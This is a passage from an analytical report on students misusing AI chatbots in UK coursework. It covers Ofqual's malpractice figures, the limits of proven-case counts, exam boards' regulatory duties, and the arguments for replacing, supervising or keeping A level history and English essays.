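| Performance-table vocational qualifications, 2024/25 | 320 | 77.2% | about 27% |
| Functional Skills, 2024/25 | 50 | 92.7% | about 4% |

The last two percentages in the right-hand column are the AI cases divided by the totals of 1,195 and 1,385 in Ofqual's *Malpractice in vocational and technical qualifications*. In the performance-table qualifications, plagiarism of all kinds rose from 4.8% of student malpractice cases in 2022/23 to 34.3% in 2024/25. Many vocational courses rely more on coursework than GCSEs and A levels do, which probably explains part of the gap. However, Ofqual told Camden that it holds no data on the reasons for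 trends, and that more reports may reflect better detection.

At GCSE and A level, AI's share of plagiarism cases rose much faster than the number of AI cases between 2024 and 2025, because other plagiarism fell by about half. Ofqual rounds its counts to the nearest five but calculates percentages from the exact numbers, so the exact counts can be estimated from the percentages. The percentages fit 157 plagiarism cases in 2024, 87 of them involving AI, and 136 in 2025, 102 of them involving AI. On those figures, cases without AI fell from 70 to 34. Some students may have switched from copying websites to using chatbots. But the boards began reporting AI plagiarism separately only in 2024, so part of the change could also come from how they label cases.

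### How many students lose a qualification over AI

Tes reported on 18 November 2026 that Bauckham had warned students they could lose an entire GCSE or A level if they used AI for coursework without disclosing it. The history and Extended Project cases show that the warning is correct. But Ofqual's headline number for this group of penalties, 1,125 cases in summer 2025, is of very little use for measuring AI misuse.

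The number covers every kind of student malpractice, and mobile phones and similar devices alone account for more than 500 of the cases. Ofqual gives this breakdown for plagiarism, to which the total of 136 adds approximate numbers:

| Penalty for plagiarism, summer 2025 | Share | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 36.0% | 49 |
| Loss of marks | 41.9% | 57 |
| Loss of aggregation or certification | 19.9% | 27 |
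| More than one type of penalty | 2.2% | 3 |

Plagiarism, with or without AI, accounts for under 3% of the 1,125 cases. The count is about 27, or at most 30 if all three mixed cases included a loss of certification.

The 1,125 cases include disqualifications from a single unit or component as well as from whole qualifications, according to Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). The share of plagiarism cases with either outcome rose from 12.7% in 2024 to 19.9% in 2025, but there were so few plagiarism cases that this was an increase of only about seven.

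### Why proven cases do not show how common misuse is

JCQ's *Malpractice* page calls malpractice "very rare". This is fair for proven malpractice, since 0.3% of GCSE, AS and A level students received a penalty of any kind in summer 2025. The claim is much less well supported for AI misuse, because most misuse could easily go uncounted.

Ofqual's figures leave out cases that nobody detects and cases that schools settle themselves before the student signs the declaration of authentication. They include only cases that end in a penalty, so they also omit those where the exam board suspected AI misuse but could not prove it. When Ofqual collected its data in November 2025, 95 malpractice cases of all kinds were still open, and it no longer asks boards to update the previous year's figures. Rounding has the smallest effect, changing each count by at most two.

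Undetected cases are probably the largest group, although nobody can count them directly. If, hypothetically, 1% of the 1,376,480 students with results in summer 2025 had misused AI in coursework, that would be nearly 14,000 students, and the 100 proven cases would be less than 1% of the true total. A rate of 1% can't be ruled out from the number of proven cases.

The longer trend also suggests that the figures miss many cases. The percentages for summer 2022, before ChatGPT, imply 86 proven plagiarism cases, and by 2025 there were 136. An increase of only about 50 cases across the whole country seems implausibly small, given that students now have a free tool that can write a whole essay.

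The 100 cases don't give a reliable rate of misuse either. The 17.5 million entries that Ofqual gives for context include timed exams, and Ofqual warns against dividing cases by entries because one case can involve several students or papers. A useful rate would need the number of students who submitted coursework and the number of them who misused AI.

Anonymous surveys of students could estimate the second number better, but only if the questions are carefully worded. A student who says they "used AI for coursework" may have used it for research that JCQ allows, or to write the conclusion. Surveys of teachers undercount misuse, because teachers can report only what they notice.

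## What does Ofqual require of exam boards, and why does it want to change some coursework?

Ofqual requires exam boards to act on risks to their qualifications before anyone knows how much harm has been done, regardless of how many cases the boards have proven. This matters for AI misuse because most of it may never be detected.

### Conditions A6 and A8

Two of Ofqual's Conditions of Recognition are most relevant to AI misuse, though neither is specific to AI. Condition A6 requires exam boards to identify and monitor risks. Condition A8 requires them to take all reasonable steps to prevent malpractice, and to investigate and manage any that occurs.

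An exam board doesn't break Condition A8 just because a student cheats, but it could presumably break A6 without any proven cheating if it had never considered how chatbots might affect its coursework. The phrase "all reasonable steps" is difficult because it sounds strict but leaves a lot open to interpretation.

Ofqual tried to make "reasonable steps" more concrete in its advice note of 27 April 2026. The note has no legal force of its own, so a board can ignore its suggestions without breaking a rule, although it might have to explain what it did instead. Ofqual says reasonable steps will vary between qualifications and should be proportionate to the risk. It gives boards factors to consider, but no scoring system and no example of an assessment that is too vulnerable to keep.

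The note is probably so general because it applies to every qualification Ofqual regulates. In 2024, Ofqual regulated about 240 awarding organisations, which issued about 11 million certificates a year, according to *Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the qualifications sector* (Ofqual, 2024).

### What makes an assessment vulnerable

Ofqual's factors are easiest to understand when applied to two very different assessments:

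| Factor | Unsupervised A level history essay | Live drama or music performance |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task, and how specific it is | The school or student usually chooses the question, often on a topic with plenty of published material | The student performs a particular piece on a particular occasion |
| What the student produces | Extended writing, which AI generates easily | Acting, singing or playing, which AI can't do in the student's place |
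| Length and timing | Up to 4,000 words, over weeks or months | Usually a matter of minutes |
| Supervision and devices | The student may write at home, on a computer with internet access | Other people watch, and the student rarely needs a device |
| Stakes and weighting | 20% of an A level that may decide a university place | Possibly just as high |

The essay is vulnerable on almost every factor. The performance is less vulnerable, even if as much depends on it, because high stakes give a student a reason to cheat but don't provide a way to do it.

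This applies only to the performance. A drama student's written portfolio about how they developed the piece has most of the essay's weaknesses. Ofqual also lists audio among the things AI can readily generate, so a music student's recorded composition is at more risk than their recital. Bauckham makes a similar distinction in art. He told Booth, in *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss*, that he worries less about work students do with paint and pens in front of their teachers, but that digital art still raises questions.

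Some of the factors are less useful than they look. Ofqual suggests that AI may struggle with a task tied to a particular context or data set, but a student can now give a chatbot the data set along with the question. Ofqual also warns that very specific tasks may encourage other kinds of malpractice. It doesn't say which, but sharing answers is an obvious candidate. Ofqual thinks high stakes can increase the risk, but so can very low stakes, since students may not see the harm in using AI for something that hardly counts.

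The history essay counts for only a fifth of the A level. If a student who would have scored 50% on their own gets 80% with a chatbot's help, their overall mark rises by six percentage points. That could easily change the grade of someone near a boundary, but it won't give a very weak student a very high grade.

### What a board can do, and what it may damage

A board that finds an assessment vulnerable can redesign the task or control more tightly how students complete it. It can also train teachers, examiners and moderators to notice misuse, and use detection tools as supporting evidence.

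All of these can have side effects. In Ofqual's example, a board that removes internet access stops students from using a chatbot, but also stops them from showing that they can research online. If the assessment is meant to test that skill, removing access makes the result less valid, even though the work is more secure.

Ofqual also tells boards to consider whether every school can apply a new control equally well. A large sixth form college with several computer rooms could supervise ten hours of typing more easily than a small school with only one. If the small school then supervises less strictly, its students have more opportunity to cheat, and the board may not find out.

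Where no effective and proportionate measure exists, Ofqual says a board may need to remove or replace the assessment, "where this is possible within regulatory requirements". That condition limits boards at A level, because Ofqual's own rules set how much of each subject is coursework. A board that no longer trusted the history essay could tighten the rules around it, but couldn't drop it unless Ofqual changed the coursework requirement.

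### How Ofqual's position hardened

In its April 2024 paper, Ofqual said it was taking a precautionary approach to AI. It saw that coursework produced outside exam conditions was under more pressure than supervised exams or practical work. But the boards had identified only "modest numbers" of cases, and Ofqual relied mostly on guidance and gathering information. It had supported JCQ's guidance in 2023, and it asked every awarding organisation to explain in an annual compliance statement how it was managing AI malpractice. It also said it was considering longer-term interventions.

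Bauckham was still noncommittal at a Festival of Education event, probably in July 2025. FE Week's *Ofqual considering 'action' amid AI coursework concerns* quotes him as saying Ofqual was looking hard at the risk to history and English coursework and considering "whether or not any action is needed". On 13 January 2026 he told MPs on the Education Committee that concern was growing, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

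In the first real escalation, Ofqual (2026) wrote to the boards on 2 March 2026, asking them to take immediate steps to improve awareness of the rules and to strengthen deterrence, detection and prevention. These steps had to include more rigorous authentication by both students and teachers. Each board was to reply by the end of March with the specific steps it would take.

Bauckham also wrote that he expected the boards' sanctions to be "fully used". This is hard to reconcile with JCQ's procedures, which tell committees to consider the least severe penalty first, and he didn't explain how a committee should do both. His letter also overstates the heaviest penalties of 2025 by treating all 1,125 as the loss of an entire GCSE or A level.

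That same week, Bauckham told a conference that his conversations with students and teachers had increased worries about the "long-term viability" of coursework. *Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham* (Chowen, 2026) reported that he called removing coursework the "ultimate sanction", and that Ofqual had its own ideas for making it cheat-proof but wanted to see the boards' proposals first. Bauckham rejected the suggestion that Ofqual had been slow, arguing that the boards are closest to schools and are responsible for setting and enforcing expectations.

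That is only a partial defence. The boards are better placed to tell a history department how to authenticate an essay, but they can't decide to drop the essay from the subject. Ofqual had identified the weakness of unsupervised coursework by April 2024, but didn't announce that it would propose changes until two years and seven months later.

In a July 2026 speech, previewed in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026), Bauckham promised "far, far more scrutiny" of any written coursework in new and reformed qualifications for 16- to 18-year-olds. These include V Levels, new vocational qualifications due to start in 2027.

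Ofqual's formal policy hardly changed. When it updated its 2024 paper on 16 July, it said that its regulatory approach "remains the same". The notice is reproduced in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children. If anything, the summary on Ofqual's website became more positive about AI. Ofqual added a line about efficiency, productivity and growth, and removed one about the new risks to non-exam assessment.

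### The announcement of 18 November 2026

In his November letter, Bauckham told awarding organisations that Ofqual would "soon" propose changes to NEA in A level history, English language, English literature, and the combined English language and literature course. Ofqual will also consider changes to other subjects where it has doubts about authenticity. Bauckham added that not all NEA is inherently vulnerable to AI.

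In March, Ofqual treated AI misuse mainly as an enforcement problem that exam boards could reduce by checking work more rigorously. By November, it was arguing that an assessment may have to change if nobody can be confident enough about who wrote the work. Under that argument, a school could follow every JCQ rule and still be unable to confirm that a student wrote their own essay.

The letter does not say what the changes will be. Ofqual could shorten the essays, have students write them under supervision, replace them with something else or abolish them. Bauckham invited the boards to send him their thoughts before any formal consultation, but set no deadline. (The letter's 30 November deadline is for replies about wearable technology in exam halls.) Ofqual does not appear to have published its proposals by early December 2026, and it has not said when they would take effect. Students now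 working on these essays can therefore assume that the current rules still apply.

### What the boards replied

The boards' replies to the March letter are not public. Bauckham told Booth in April that the boards had made "some interesting proposals", but all four boards that Schools Week asked refused to release their letters. JCQ said only that it was monitoring the risks, would strengthen its guidance and support for teachers, and would continue to develop models to detect AI.

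Some of the replies may have led to JCQ's sensible but small 2026/27 changes to the declarations and to schools' coursework policies. Bauckham said in March that he would judge the quality of the replies before deciding whether to go further. In November he thanked the boards for what they had done but announced that he would still change the assessments, so he presumably did not find the replies sufficient for history and English.

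In 2025 Ofqual announced new powers to publicly rebuke exam boards that break its rules, but neither of the 2026 letters accuses a board of breaking a Condition.

### The evidence Ofqual could publish

The November letter relies on what teachers and boards have told Ofqual and gives no data. More evidence may exist, since Booth reported in March that Ofqual had been investigating the relationship between students' performance in exams and in longer essays.

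Such a comparison could reveal more than the count of proven cases, because it doesn't depend on catching students. Suppose students used to average 70% on their history essay and 60% in the exams. If the essay average rose to 75% after 2022 while the exam average stayed the same, something would have changed in the coursework. Ofqual could also check whether exam marks now predicted essay marks less well, which might happen if chatbots helped weaker students most.

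Neither result would prove misuse. Teachers might have marked more generously, boards could have adjusted their standards, or students might have used AI for research in ways that JCQ allows. But a large shift in the essay subjects and none in, say, live performance would be hard to explain without AI. Ofqual would make a much stronger case for its proposals if it published this analysis with them.

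### The case for replacing or supervising the essay

Bauckham's main argument, in Schools Week's *We all must do more to prevent AI coursework cheating*, is that a grade becomes "meaningless" when it is given to AI-generated work. This is right about the essay but too strong for the whole A level, since 80% of the marks in history and English still come from exams. The unfairness to other students is a better argument. If two students do equally well in the exams and one gains six points from a chatbot's essay, a university sees only that this student has the better grade.

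He also points out that some universities are moving away from unsupervised work, such as UCL's law school, which decided to use more in-person assessment. But a law school can do this for its own students with its own staff, while a change to A level history has to work in every school that teaches it, with whatever rooms and teachers each has.

He also argues that students who use AI miss the learning that coursework is supposed to provide. This is a good reason to stop them using AI but a poor reason to abolish coursework, since abolishing it would also deprive honest students of that learning.

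### The case for keeping it

The main reason for keeping coursework is that it can test skills that a timed exam can't, and JCQ says the boards value it for this reason. *International approaches writing assessment in age of AI*, a comparison of several countries by Scotland's exam body, SQA, describes lightly supervised coursework as particularly vulnerable to AI. But it also cites a 2026 OECD report on the value of assessed extended writing for testing creativity and analytical and critical thinking.

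Choosing what to read is one such skill. Pearson's *A level History coursework artificial intelligence (AI) guidance* tells students not to use AI to select the historical works they analyse, because the mark scheme rewards the selection itself. An exam can't test this skill if the paper prints the extracts.

Unfortunately, it is also one of the hardest skills to protect. A student could ask a chatbot which historians disagree about the causes of the English Civil War, read three of them and write an excellent essay. The text wouldn't show that the student had asked the chatbot, and supervising the writing wouldn't reveal it either. Marks may therefore no longer reliably measure the skill that best justifies the history essay, and defenders of the essay need an answer to this.

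Redrafting is easier to defend, because students doing coursework can go back to the sources and rebuild an argument that doesn't work, while students who notice the problem halfway through an exam have little time to fix it. Bauckham accepts that this process can be valuable, and says many teachers have urged him not to "default to the easy option" of removing coursework.

Some schools would still teach research and redrafting if these skills earned no marks, but a department short of time would probably put the exam first. Students could also do the Extended Project, but that is coursework too, and one of JCQ's published AI cases involved it.

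Without coursework, A level history and English would also depend entirely on exams, which would be bad for students who think well but slowly, or who are ill during the exams. This is a strong objection to replacing the essay with another exam paper, but a much weaker one to having students write the essay in class over several weeks.

### Could a compromise work?

Bauckham has suggested two ways to keep the essay. One is to add checkpoints where the teacher reviews the work with the student and signs it off. Three ten-minute checkpoints for each of 25 students would take a teacher 12.5 hours. A student could still use AI between checkpoints, but would have to produce a believable series of drafts and discuss each one, which is more work than pasting in a finished essay.

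The other is to require more references and footnotes, to show that the student hasn't just asked ChatGPT for the whole thing. This looks weak, because chatbots that search the web can supply real references, and a teacher would have to check whether the student had read them.

Supervised writing seems more promising. Students would research the topic in their own time, as they do now, then write the essay in class without internet access. At 500 words an hour, a 4,000-word essay would take eight hours, so Ofqual might have to shorten it. Schools would also have to control what students bring in and check their notes, because the student in JCQ's criminology case had copied from AI-generated notes. A student who has to turn brief notes into a long argument will probably need to understand it, even if a chatbot helped to plan it.

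A more radical option is to let students use AI openly and mark how well they use it. Ofqual's advice note allows this where using AI is part of what the assessment is meant to test, as long as the board sets clear limits. But a board couldn't introduce it into A level history on its own, because Ofqual's 2024 paper leaves that decision to the body that sets a subject's national content, which for A levels is the Department for Education. Open AI use would also do little to develop a student's ability to build an argument unaided, which history and English teachers presumably still want to assess.
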